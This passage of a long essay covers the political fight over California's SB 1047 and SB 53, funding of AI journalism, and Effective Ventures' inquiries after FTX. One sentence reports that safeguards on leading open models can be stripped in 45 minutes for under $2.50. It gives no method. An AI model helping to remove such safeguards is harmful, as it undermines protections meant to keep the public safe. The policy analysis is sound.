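The Brookings assessment came out on 27 September, more than a month after legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. Y Combinator's version was false, but it probably helped change the bill before an independent institution assessed it in detail.

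### The "kill switch" and open models

Developers of open models publish them for anyone to download and modify. Critics argued that the bill would end such releases, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community".

Wiener replied that the shutdown rule applied only to models still under the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill in June to make this clear. Brookings found that the amendment had left some doubt, because it limited the rule to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but another phrase still applied the rule to "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators fixed the wording in August. Li was therefore wrong about what Wiener intended, but she had some reason to misread the text.

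The stronger objection was that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued this in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published. Brookings partly agreed, because people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless. But a jury might decide the same under existing negligence law, and in July 2024 no publicly released model was large enough for the bill to cover.

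Supporters spent much of their effort refuting the kill-switch claim, which was easier to refute than the claim that liability would discourage open releases. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called the kill-switch claim one of a16z's two dominant falsehoods and did not discuss the one about liability.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety and testified for the bill on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded to sell AI safety tools, launched publicly. Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks might profit from a market that his own bill would create by requiring outside audits of AI models. Its reporter also thought Hendrycks might gain power over the industry if his company's tools became the standard for safety.

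Hendrycks answered on X that the audits would be like an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it promised. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires replied that such an auditor would still need data, which Shade, one of Gray Swan's first products, could collect. It added that the company's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while he had described himself only as an adviser.

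Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on the bill and that its business did not depend on it. But it said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Fortune (2024) recalled the episode in November.

Of the four attacks, this one raised the best question about a safety advocate's conduct. A law that makes companies test their models would help anyone who sells testing tools, even if they don't do audits. There is no evidence that Hendrycks wrote the audit clause for his own benefit. The California State Assembly's analysis lists third-party audits among a committee's amendments, so the idea may not have come from his group. Still, he could have prevented the controversy by giving up his stake before he testified.

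Supporters then exaggerated Hendrycks's sacrifice. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in AI companies. After readers objected, Alexander explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth much less. He added that Hendrycks said he had turned down $20 million of equity in Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks also advised.

The bill's opponents had larger financial interests and faced less scrutiny over them. Li's *Fortune* article did not mention that a16z had invested in her AI company, which was worth a billion dollars according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). But even a small stake was news in Hendrycks's case because he claimed to be acting for the public, while readers expect a venture capital firm to protect its investments.

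### Objections to the bill itself

Ball also objected to the bill for reasons unrelated to its sponsors. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he argued that the bill tried to do too much at once. It combined liability, audits, whistleblower protection, customer checks at data centres and a public computing cluster, and only liability had received much public debate. He had a point about the customer checks, which hardly anyone on either side discussed even though they would have brought a new group of companies under the law.

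Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, objected to regulating the technology at all. He told KQED that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks" when it should have dealt with actual applications. a16z argued that the state should punish people who misuse models and leave the developers alone.

Alexander replied that regulating how people use AI fails in the cases the bill was about. If terrorists adapt a published model to help make a weapon, a rule about its use will not stop them. The dispute depends on which harms people have in mind. Rules on uses work well for a bank that assesses loans with AI, because regulators can find and fine the bank, but they do much less to prevent a catastrophe caused by people who already ignore the law.

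Some of a16z's technical objections were weaker. It warned that the bill would soon cover many startups, and counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But those models had passed that limit in their original training, and the limit applied to computing power used to *fine-tune* a model the bill already covered. The firm also called the $100 million limit largely meaningless, but it would have protected small companies as computing got cheaper. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices then halved, the bill would no longer apply to a run of that size.

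The firm was right that some startups had raised well over $100 million and might spend it on training. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, raised a different problem with the threshold. He supported making developers more accountable, but worried that public bodies and coalitions of researchers that train models could not comply as easily as a large company.

### Newsom's veto

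Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored how and where people used a model, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He used none of the four attacks, and did not mention effective altruism, prison, open models or Hendrycks.

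Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted any rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice.

The governor's stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and the attacks could have influenced him indirectly. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she publicly opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi's opposition in its letter. The attacks may have mattered most by giving prominent Democrats a respectable reason to oppose a popular bill.

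### How supporters explained the defeat

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten is the most detailed account of the defeat from the supporters' side. He relied largely on anonymous sources who had worked to pass the bill, so the post reflects what they wanted others to know.

Alexander blamed Newsom and his donors. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander concluded that people like Conway won because they had spent decades gaining political influence, while the safety community was new to politics. That is plausible, but his evidence resembles Ball's about the housing grants. A donor and a politician wanted the same thing, and Alexander inferred that the money was the reason.

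Alexander also tried to show that opponents had exaggerated the danger to the industry. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected the bill to cause. Four leading AI stocks rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to ruin large companies. It is weaker evidence about startups, whose shares are not publicly traded, although he argued that harm to startups would have hurt the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to them.

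Among the supporters' own choices, Alexander gave most attention to their choice of allies. Some supporters wondered whether to join unions, actors and AI ethics critics in backing a much broader bill. Ball warned that this would turn AI safety into a generic anti-technology cause. Alexander was more open to it, partly because left-wing magazines had covered the fight more fairly than he expected. He also thought that the safety community, by opposing big technology companies, had answered the charge that it was secretly helping them.

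He thought the concessions had achieved too little, since most companies kept opposing the bill after Wiener had weakened it. By his own account, they did win over Anthropic, but that wasn't enough. He was cheerful about the timing, because an early defeat had put everyone's position on record, and he expected a victory within a few years.

Alexander praised the sponsors but did not ask whether a group with so much Open Philanthropy money should have been one of them, whether Hendrycks should have dealt with his stake sooner, or whether the bill should have been smaller. A more practical question is why the bill's supporters didn't know what Newsom would sign. In July 2024, after the Senate had passed the bill, Wiener told Goldman that his team was contacting the governor's office and would "love" some feedback.

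The sponsors' official statements contained even less self-criticism. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) blamed Newsom for giving up the country's best chance of sensible rules. That is normal for a press release, and groups planning another bill had good reason not to publicize their mistakes.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, suggests that he had learned more from the defeat than the public accounts showed. His office says he built it on the recommendations of Newsom's experts. California State Assembly analysts called it narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

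| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above a computing threshold and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and explain how the company handles catastrophic risk |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
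| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both protected whistleblowers and planned for CalCompute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

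The changes are close to Ball's recommendations. He had suggested separate efforts on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and Wiener kept the last two. This doesn't prove that Ball persuaded him, because *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) had also urged supporters to adapt their future efforts, and the governor's experts gave Wiener a much more reliable indication of what the governor would sign. Still, criticism of the bill's substance predicted the next law far better than the arguments about effective altruism or Hendrycks did.

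Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also casts doubt on his explanation for vetoing SB 1047. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed a law that applied mainly to the largest developers. He might have thought a crude threshold was acceptable when the duties were light. But SB 1047's liability and duty of care provisions, which companies had fought hardest, probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

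Alexander had mocked Newsom's promise to find better rules, comparing it to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. His hope that the safety community might win "next year" was about half right, since Newsom found new rules within a year, but they were much weaker than the ones he had rejected.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The attacks continued against supporters of SB 53, a narrower bill. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and several other nonprofits that had criticised the company. Calvin, who had moved to Encode, said that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former employees, and documents about SB 53.

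Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He thought it fair to ask who was funding Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. The same week, Trump's adviser David Sacks also questioned safety groups' motives, an argument the White House campaign of 2026 took much further. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the two men had accused some advocates of serving themselves or "billionaire puppet masters", and that safety groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them.

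Kwon's question about funding was reasonable, since a group that takes part in a lawsuit should expect people to ask whether one side is paying it. The request for documents about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because a state transparency bill had little to do with Musk's case.

The subpoenas were also more intrusive than anything a16z or Pirate Wires had done in 2024. Pirate Wires relied on public statements and a company website, and Hendrycks chose how to respond. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena must hand over documents or pay lawyers to contest it, even if it has done nothing wrong. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and no evidence seems to have emerged that he paid for its work on SB 53.

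## Who pays for journalism about AI

In October 2025, NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI had already asked who was paying its critics. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company then complained privately to NBC about the reporter's pay, which came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, rather than about the reporting. Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter and was mentioned in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

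A donor can affect the news without editing articles, by choosing which reporters to pay and what they cover. The journalist Jon Greenberg, advising newsrooms on grants, writes that the money shouldn't affect editorial independence but "will affect newsroom assignment priorities".

Suppose a donor pays ten reporters who each write 30 stories a year. If the donor picked applicants at random, 15 of the 300 stories (5%) would be about the donor's own decisions. The reporters it actually picks write only 3 (1%), even though nobody interferes with their work.

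### Bankman-Fried's media money

Before FTX failed, Bankman-Fried put money into at least five media organisations. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried is where media patronage was always headed* lists Vox, The Intercept, ProPublica, Semafor and the Law and Justice Journalism Project. The grants to Vox, The Intercept and ProPublica came from Building a Stronger Future, a foundation he ran with his brother Gabe. The brothers invested in Semafor personally, according to Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder*. The Fine Print's *Sam Bankman-Fried's media money* (2022) reports how much three of the outlets had received. NewsBusters, a conservative site, reports the larger sum that The Intercept was expecting.

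| Outlet | Money | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | $1.6 million of a promised $5 million | Pandemics and biosecurity | Promised to return it in December 2022 and agreed terms with FTX's estate in November 2023 |
| The Intercept | $500,000 of a promised $4 million | Pandemic prevention and biosafety | Undecided at the end of 2022 |
| Vox's Future Perfect | $200,000 | Obstacles to technological progress | Promised to return it |
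| Semafor | An investment that Lovely put at $10 million | Starting the company | Planned to buy the stake back in 2023 |

These outlets were fairly open about the money. ProPublica (2022) announced its grant in a press release that February. Vox disclosed its grant when it covered FTX's collapse, as Fox News' *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried denies he was trying to buy influence* noted. Semafor co-founder Ben Smith said the site disclosed the investment whenever it reported on Bankman-Fried or FTX, according to The Post Millennial's *FTX crypto bro showered media orgs*. The clearest lapse came a year after FTX's collapse, when Semafor blamed effective altruism for OpenAI's board crisis without mentioning that Bankman-Fried had helped pay for Semafor's launch.

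It isn't clear that Sam Bankman-Fried's money protected him from the press. CoinDesk broke the FTX story with a leaked balance sheet, and Blockworks quotes a podcaster's complaint about the outlets he funded that "they all took it, and none of them broke the story". But Forbes, The New York Times and The Washington Post didn't break it either, and they told the conservative Daily Wire, for *Left-of-Center Media Accepted Millions From Democrat Donor*, that they had taken nothing from him. The money also had little time to change anyone's coverage of him, since Vox's grant dated from August 2022 and Semafor had only just launched when FTX failed.

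Afterwards, both outlets published some of the most damaging stories about him. They deserve credit for this, though investigating a donor takes less courage once he has gone bankrupt. Semafor reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees had considered complaints about him in 2018. Kelsey Piper of Future Perfect published messages in which he cursed regulators and made light of his own talk about ethics.

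The money had a clearer effect on what the outlets covered. ProPublica planned to use its grant to hire seven people, including three reporters and a data reporter, to cover pandemics and "biothreats", including laboratory security. Biosecurity was one of Bankman-Fried's main philanthropic causes, and The Intercept's grant was for much the same subject. ProPublica continued the work with other money after it dropped him. The reporting may well have been worth doing, and pandemics were already a prominent subject in 2022. Still, his interests influenced whom a major newsroom hired. Bankman-Fried denied that he was trying to buy influence, but a donor can affect which subjects get covered without seeking favorable coverage of himself.

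### How Tarbell works

Tarbell, which began in 2022, depends much more on the AI safety community's donors than any of those outlets depended on Bankman-Fried. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in the Trace database, records nearly $26 million from 11 funders by late 2026. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%. The Future of Life Institute, the donor in the NBC dispute, gave $150,000, or less than 1%.

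The Tarbell Center's best-known programme trains reporters for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine. Tarbell's *Fellowship* lists salaries from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Host newsrooms have included Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The number of fellows rose from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Tarbell also gives individual reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000. Creative Writing News reports that the judges have included Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer, and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. It calls the panel independent, which is an overstatement because Tarbell publishes Transformer.

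In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported a much larger programme of grants to whole newsrooms, which Tarbell will make by the end of 2027. Tarbell's earlier grants totalled only about $400,000 over four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The first two recipients were NPR's Power and Influence team, with $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a show that Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR, with $480,000. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell hadn't interfered. Newton had also judged applications for Tarbell and now benefits from its largest known award, though nothing suggests that he had a say in it.

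Under Tarbell's independence policy, donors have no say in its work, and Tarbell has no say in what its fellows and grantees publish. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

Transformer, by contrast, has a stated point of view. Its staff cover AI on the assumption that transformative systems might arrive soon and might be dangerous, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Its reporters may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and they promise to disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one.

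The policy requires disclosure of romantic and financial relationships but not friendships. That is an ordinary newsroom rule, but it leaves out many relationships in a field where donors, researchers and company founders have often been friends or housemates.

Some donors are also sources. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation in 2025 after several Tarbell journalists contacted him for articles. He said they asked better questions and made fewer errors than their senior colleagues, and that their questions were often critical. His praise is informative, but readers of those articles would want to know if someone quoted in them had since helped fund the reporter.

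Tarbell returned that money in September 2026, along with everything else it had raised through Manifund's website, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda for Bankman-Fried. This shows that Tarbell is willing to return money over such concerns, but the refund was only $28,650, about 0.1% of its recorded income, so it doesn't show what Tarbell would do if it depended on the donor.

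### The complaints against Tarbell

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by that year's fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects and that many of the articles' angles were popular with effective altruists.

The examples don't fit that conclusion well. They include deepfakes, bigoted chatbots, cheating and datacentre energy use, which are present harms that AI ethics critics accuse the safety community of ignoring. The Examiner also published no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. In 2025 most technology desks were writing about deepfakes and datacentres, whether or not they had a grant.

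A better study would compare stories by fellows with stories by colleagues on the same desk in the same months. Readers would classify the subjects and the people criticised without seeing the bylines. This would still miss some of the effect, because a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter may publish more about AI overall. A possible example, reported by the Examiner, is NBC, which took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs.

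Tani's own outlet briefly hosted a fellow in 2025 but published none of the fellow's work. He thought fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He asked an expert on media ethics in nonprofits to comment on the arrangement, and the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

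Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that fellows and newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the NBC report instead of addressing its findings. He was right that the source of a salary can't make a true report false, but his reply did not cover how Tarbell chooses people and subjects.

Dossier's June 2026 polemic, *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, makes this point best. Judges score the applications for reporting grants and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so they influence the news before anyone has written a word. The polemic is much weaker on disclosure. It claims that readers cannot know about the money, but opens by describing the line at the end of each funded article that discloses it.

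The disclosure line usually names Tarbell, which few readers have heard of, rather than Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of the money. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends that newsrooms disclose their donor funding under every article and name any donor the story mentions. By that standard, NBC should have disclosed the Future of Life Institute's connection from the start, even though the money reached the reporter through Tarbell, and OpenAI's complaint about this was fair.

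### Do funded reporters investigate their funders?

Tarbell's calls for applications give some idea of what it wants reporters to investigate. *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* (Otoibhi) lists six areas for the 2026 reporting grants: leading AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, governments and militaries, jobs, and China. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) gives a similar list for the $10 million fund but adds lobbying and campaign finance. Neither list mentions foundations or AI safety organisations, though a reporter could probably fit a story about what Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant had achieved under politics or AI companies.

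*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page, lists 12 stories that Tarbell is proud to have supported, on subjects such as military drones, gambling bots, AI benchmarks and OpenAI's record on child safety. Judging by the titles, none is about a decision by one of Tarbell's donors. Tarbell chose this small selection to impress donors, so it is weak evidence about its reporters' work as a whole. Still, including a story about Coefficient Giving would have been a very good way to promote the firewall.

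The best evidence that grants don't lead reporters to drop stories comes from Canada, where the government has spent more than C$128 million since 2019 on reporters for local news. Chris Arsenault of Western University surveyed some of them, and none could name a story they had wanted to pursue but couldn't, according to Renton Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn't skew news* (2026). About two-thirds worried that the grants might look like a conflict of interest. Arsenault did find several cases in which advertisers had interfered with coverage.

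This is reassuring about interference, but Arsenault studied mostly small-town reporters and a government without Tarbell's interest in AI. His survey also couldn't detect the effect of selection, because reporters who were hired can't say what rejected applicants would have written.

Reporters at other outlets did most of the examining of the safety community's decisions. Semafor and TIME investigated the warnings about Bankman-Fried, and Politico and the Washington Examiner reported on the Horizon fellows. TIME has also hosted four Tarbell fellows, which shows at least that an outlet can both host them and investigate effective altruists.

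NPR will be a better test of the firewall. Its Power and Influence team will use Tarbell's grant to cover how AI affects politics and money, a subject that in 2026 includes the political funds that back AI safety as well as those that oppose it. If the team investigates only one side, the firewall will look less convincing.

Other funders prefer different questions. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000 to investigate surveillance, datacentres and the models that governments use to make decisions. In the announcement, the Center accuses big technology companies of promoting "extinction narratives". Its fellows and Tarbell's will both do accountability reporting on AI, but their subjects differ largely because different organisations chose them.

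### Money from the AI industry

OpenAI also pays news organisations. With Microsoft, it backed a $10 million programme for big-city newspapers, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). The same month, OpenAI announced a licensing deal covering more than 40 Hearst newspapers, including the San Francisco Chronicle, which covers OpenAI's home city. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes the Lenfest money as paying for engineers who build tools, not for reporters. The Lenfest money should therefore affect which stories a newspaper pursues less than Tarbell's does, but it gives publishers a reason not to upset OpenAI. Publishers should disclose it when they write about the company, just as NBC should have disclosed its reporter's funding.

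Investors have media outlets of their own. Andreessen Horowitz published its interview attacking SB 1047 on its own website, so the firm's interest was obvious. Pirate Wires, which questioned Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, has a less obvious connection to investors. Mike Solana founded it while he was an executive at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Its question about Hendrycks was still a good one. Critics who accept that should also accept that Tarbell's funding doesn't refute the NBC story.

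The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in December 2025, is much harder to defend. In April 2026 someone calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode for comment on an AI bill. Tyler Johnston, whose group the Midas Project campaigns on AI companies' conduct, investigated for Model Republic and found no sign that Chen existed. His article, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, reports that the site named no editors or reporters, and that a detection program classified 69% of its 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written.

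Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code supported the result. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a record of an automated review that had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision. Someone had published them anyway, typically about ten seconds after resolving the last problem the program had flagged.

Johnston traced links from Acutus to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political fund. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, the fund replied that it had known nothing about the site, that a contractor had apparently used it, and that the fund had ended the contract. The evidence ties the site to the fund's contractor but doesn't show that the fund's leaders ordered the articles. Either way, Acutus failed to disclose to its readers who ran it or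 who paid for it.

The fund's main backers are publicly known. Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). But its sister organisation, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat.

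Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* investigated who funds Build American AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group, told the reporters that it had four funders, including OpenAI. OpenAI denied donating to the group, and Leading the Future's spokesman said that OpenAI had never funded any Leading the Future affiliate. The records that would settle the dispute are private.

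## How the community investigates itself after a scandal

Private records also limited what members of the AI safety community could learn about their own institutions after FTX failed. Most of the internal inquiry took place at Effective Ventures, which repaid $26.8 million to FTX's estate. Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that employed the staff and held the money of about a dozen projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours, and groups that work mainly on AI, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two of the trustees, Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, had also helped give away FTX's money.

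### Silence on legal advice

MacAskill, the Centre and 80,000 Hours published statements soon after the collapse. Effective Ventures then required its staff and trustees to get approval before speaking publicly about FTX. That November, Shakeel Hashim, then the Centre's head of communications and now the editor of Transformer, explained on the movement's forum why readers were hearing so little.

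Zachary Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), published almost two years later, gives the fullest account of this policy. Robinson inherited the policy when he became interim chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. He writes that lawyers strongly and repeatedly advised against public statements, because FTX's bankruptcy lawyers might use any careless remark to demand more money. The charity also didn't yet know the facts, and it took time to establish even how much of FTX's money it held.

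The projects shared a legal identity, so one employee's comment could have exposed all of them to a lawsuit. The Centre might have wanted to discuss FTX, but a project with no interest in the subject would have run the same legal risk for no benefit.

The charity relaxed the rules in late December and again, more substantially, in February 2023. Robinson thinks they were still too strict. When his colleagues pressed outside lawyers to explain their advice, they often found that it was broader than necessary, but few people had time to do this. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, and the charity's lawyers advised against it each time. Robinson isn't sure whether the policy was a mistake. It may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but he believes it seriously hurt members' efforts to understand what had happened and made them lose trust in leaders.

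The legal danger explains the first year of silence better than it explains what followed. Effective Ventures announced its settlement with FTX's estate in December 2023. MacAskill published his reflections in April 2024, and Robinson's account appeared that October.

### What Mintz looked for

Shortly after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Jason Halperin, who had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor, led a team that interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz finished in September 2023. According to its published finding, it had no evidence that any employee, trustee or project leader at the charity knew of the fraud.

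When a reader asked for independent confirmation, Halperin replied in the comments on Effective Ventures' announcement that the summary was accurate. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. The conclusion is therefore well supported, but it doesn't cover which trustees had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, or what anyone did to check FTX before accepting its money.

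Robinson says Effective Ventures hired Mintz to prepare for lawsuits, to show the British regulator that it was taking the initiative, and to find out whether anyone should lose a position of influence. A charity preparing for lawsuits has good reason to keep its findings private, and Effective Ventures said that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege. Members who wanted to learn from the affair needed a document written for them, and Mintz had not produced one. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

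### The regulator's inquiry

On 19 November 2022, the British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and used its legal powers to obtain documents from the trustees and others. Unlike Mintz, it did not work for the charity. But its remit covered only how the trustees had protected the charity's property and governed the organisation, so it had no reason to ask whether the movement's leaders should have promoted Bankman-Fried.

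The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praised what the trustees did after the bankruptcy. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity still held from FTX, asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection before dealing with the money, and excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about it. The charity later returned about $4.2 million, its share of the joint settlement.

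The Commission was more critical of the charity's earlier governance. The charity had not trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts of interest, and it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022. Staff had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Two trustees also had roles at FTX's charitable arm, so it could be unclear whom they were acting for. The Commission found no evidence that this had led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX's grants.

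Effective Ventures (2024) responded that the inquiry had found no wrongdoing, and welcomed the conclusion that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". The Commission wrote at the start of that same sentence that the inquiry had "highlighted weaknesses within the charity and its governance".

The charity's public account of its finances also changed. When the inquiry became public, Effective Ventures (2023) said that the British charity did not rely on FTX-related funds for its future operations. Robinson later said that both charities had been in a financial crisis after counting on millions more from FTX over the coming years. Both statements can be true, since the first covered only one charity and may have assumed new budgets, but it would not have led readers to suspect a financial crisis.

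### Why Rebecca Kagan left

By October 2024, everyone who had sat on either board when FTX collapsed had left. Some were exhausted, and some could contribute little because they had to stay out of any discussion of FTX. One British trustee resigned after unrelated allegations of sexual misconduct. A member commenting on *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* welcomed MacAskill's and Beckstead's departures because of their conflicts of interest.

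Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American board in 2023 for a different reason. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023) said that she disagreed with the boards' strategy over the previous few months. It listed Beckstead, who had run FTX's foundation, among the trustees who remained.

Kagan explained herself in April 2024. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and tied the community to FTX. She also wrote that they were uninterested in reform or investigation after the fraud came out. She wanted outsiders to investigate these mistakes and publish what they found.

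A former trustee's complaint carries unusual weight because she had seen more of the private discussion than almost any other critic. However, she didn't publish her evidence, and other trustees may have disagreed with her. Her departure does show that the replacement of the boards is poor evidence of reform, since at least one person left because of the lack of reform.

### The argument over an independent inquiry

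The same month, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024) whether anyone was being paid to work out "did we screw up". As far as he knew, nobody was. He first thought Mintz had investigated only the charity's legal risk, but later decided the investigation had probably been slightly broader.

Supporters of an inquiry could point to questions that the public record left open. Bankman-Fried had sat on the Centre's board, worked there briefly just before he founded Alameda, and been one of its largest early donors, but no leader had set these facts out together. MacAskill said he heard about the 2018 dispute at Alameda only afterwards, while TIME's sources said he was warned in the weeks before it came to a head. Nobody had explained who read the July 2022 warning that the government was investigating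 Bankman-Fried, or what they did about it. Someone with access to old messages could probably settle much of this.

Robinson doubts that an inquiry would succeed. Prosecutors, journalists and authors have already covered the story, so anything new would have to come from people with private knowledge and little reason to share it. They might talk if the investigator promised to publish only anonymous generalities, but such a report would not restore anyone's trust. He also thinks sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, while members would find an outsider's conclusions too crude.

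That is a serious objection to an inquiry into who knew what. It is a weaker objection to a review of how the institutions worked, which would not need to identify anyone. Robinson, an insider, disclosed in his own post that in 2022 some projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. Neither the Charity Commission's report nor Mintz's published finding mentions this, so there was evidently still something to learn from people willing to share what they knew.

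His objection about cost is also open to question. If a new inquiry cost $750,000, as much as Mintz and the related work, it would pay for itself by reducing the chance of another $26.8 million loss by about three percentage points, even if a second scandal did no other harm. That reduction would depend on people acting on the inquiry's findings.

Some members also doubted that an inquiry would help, because they expected it to show only how rumours about Bankman-Fried had spread. They compared the community to a bank that relied on rumours to catch fraud, and said such a bank would need better controls. Others answered that the community still relied on rumours, and that documenting how these had failed might persuade people to replace them. They also objected to the word "rumours", since former colleagues had described specific acts of dishonesty that they had seen themselves.

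Both sides may be partly right. People can design donor checks without knowing exactly what happened in 2018, but to judge a leader who vouched for Bankman-Fried after hearing the complaints, they need to know what that leader heard. Nobody appears to have carried out the public inquiry that Kagan wanted. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's research on ministers would roughly predict this, because the people with the money and authority to order an inquiry included those it might embarrass.

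### What members and the public thought

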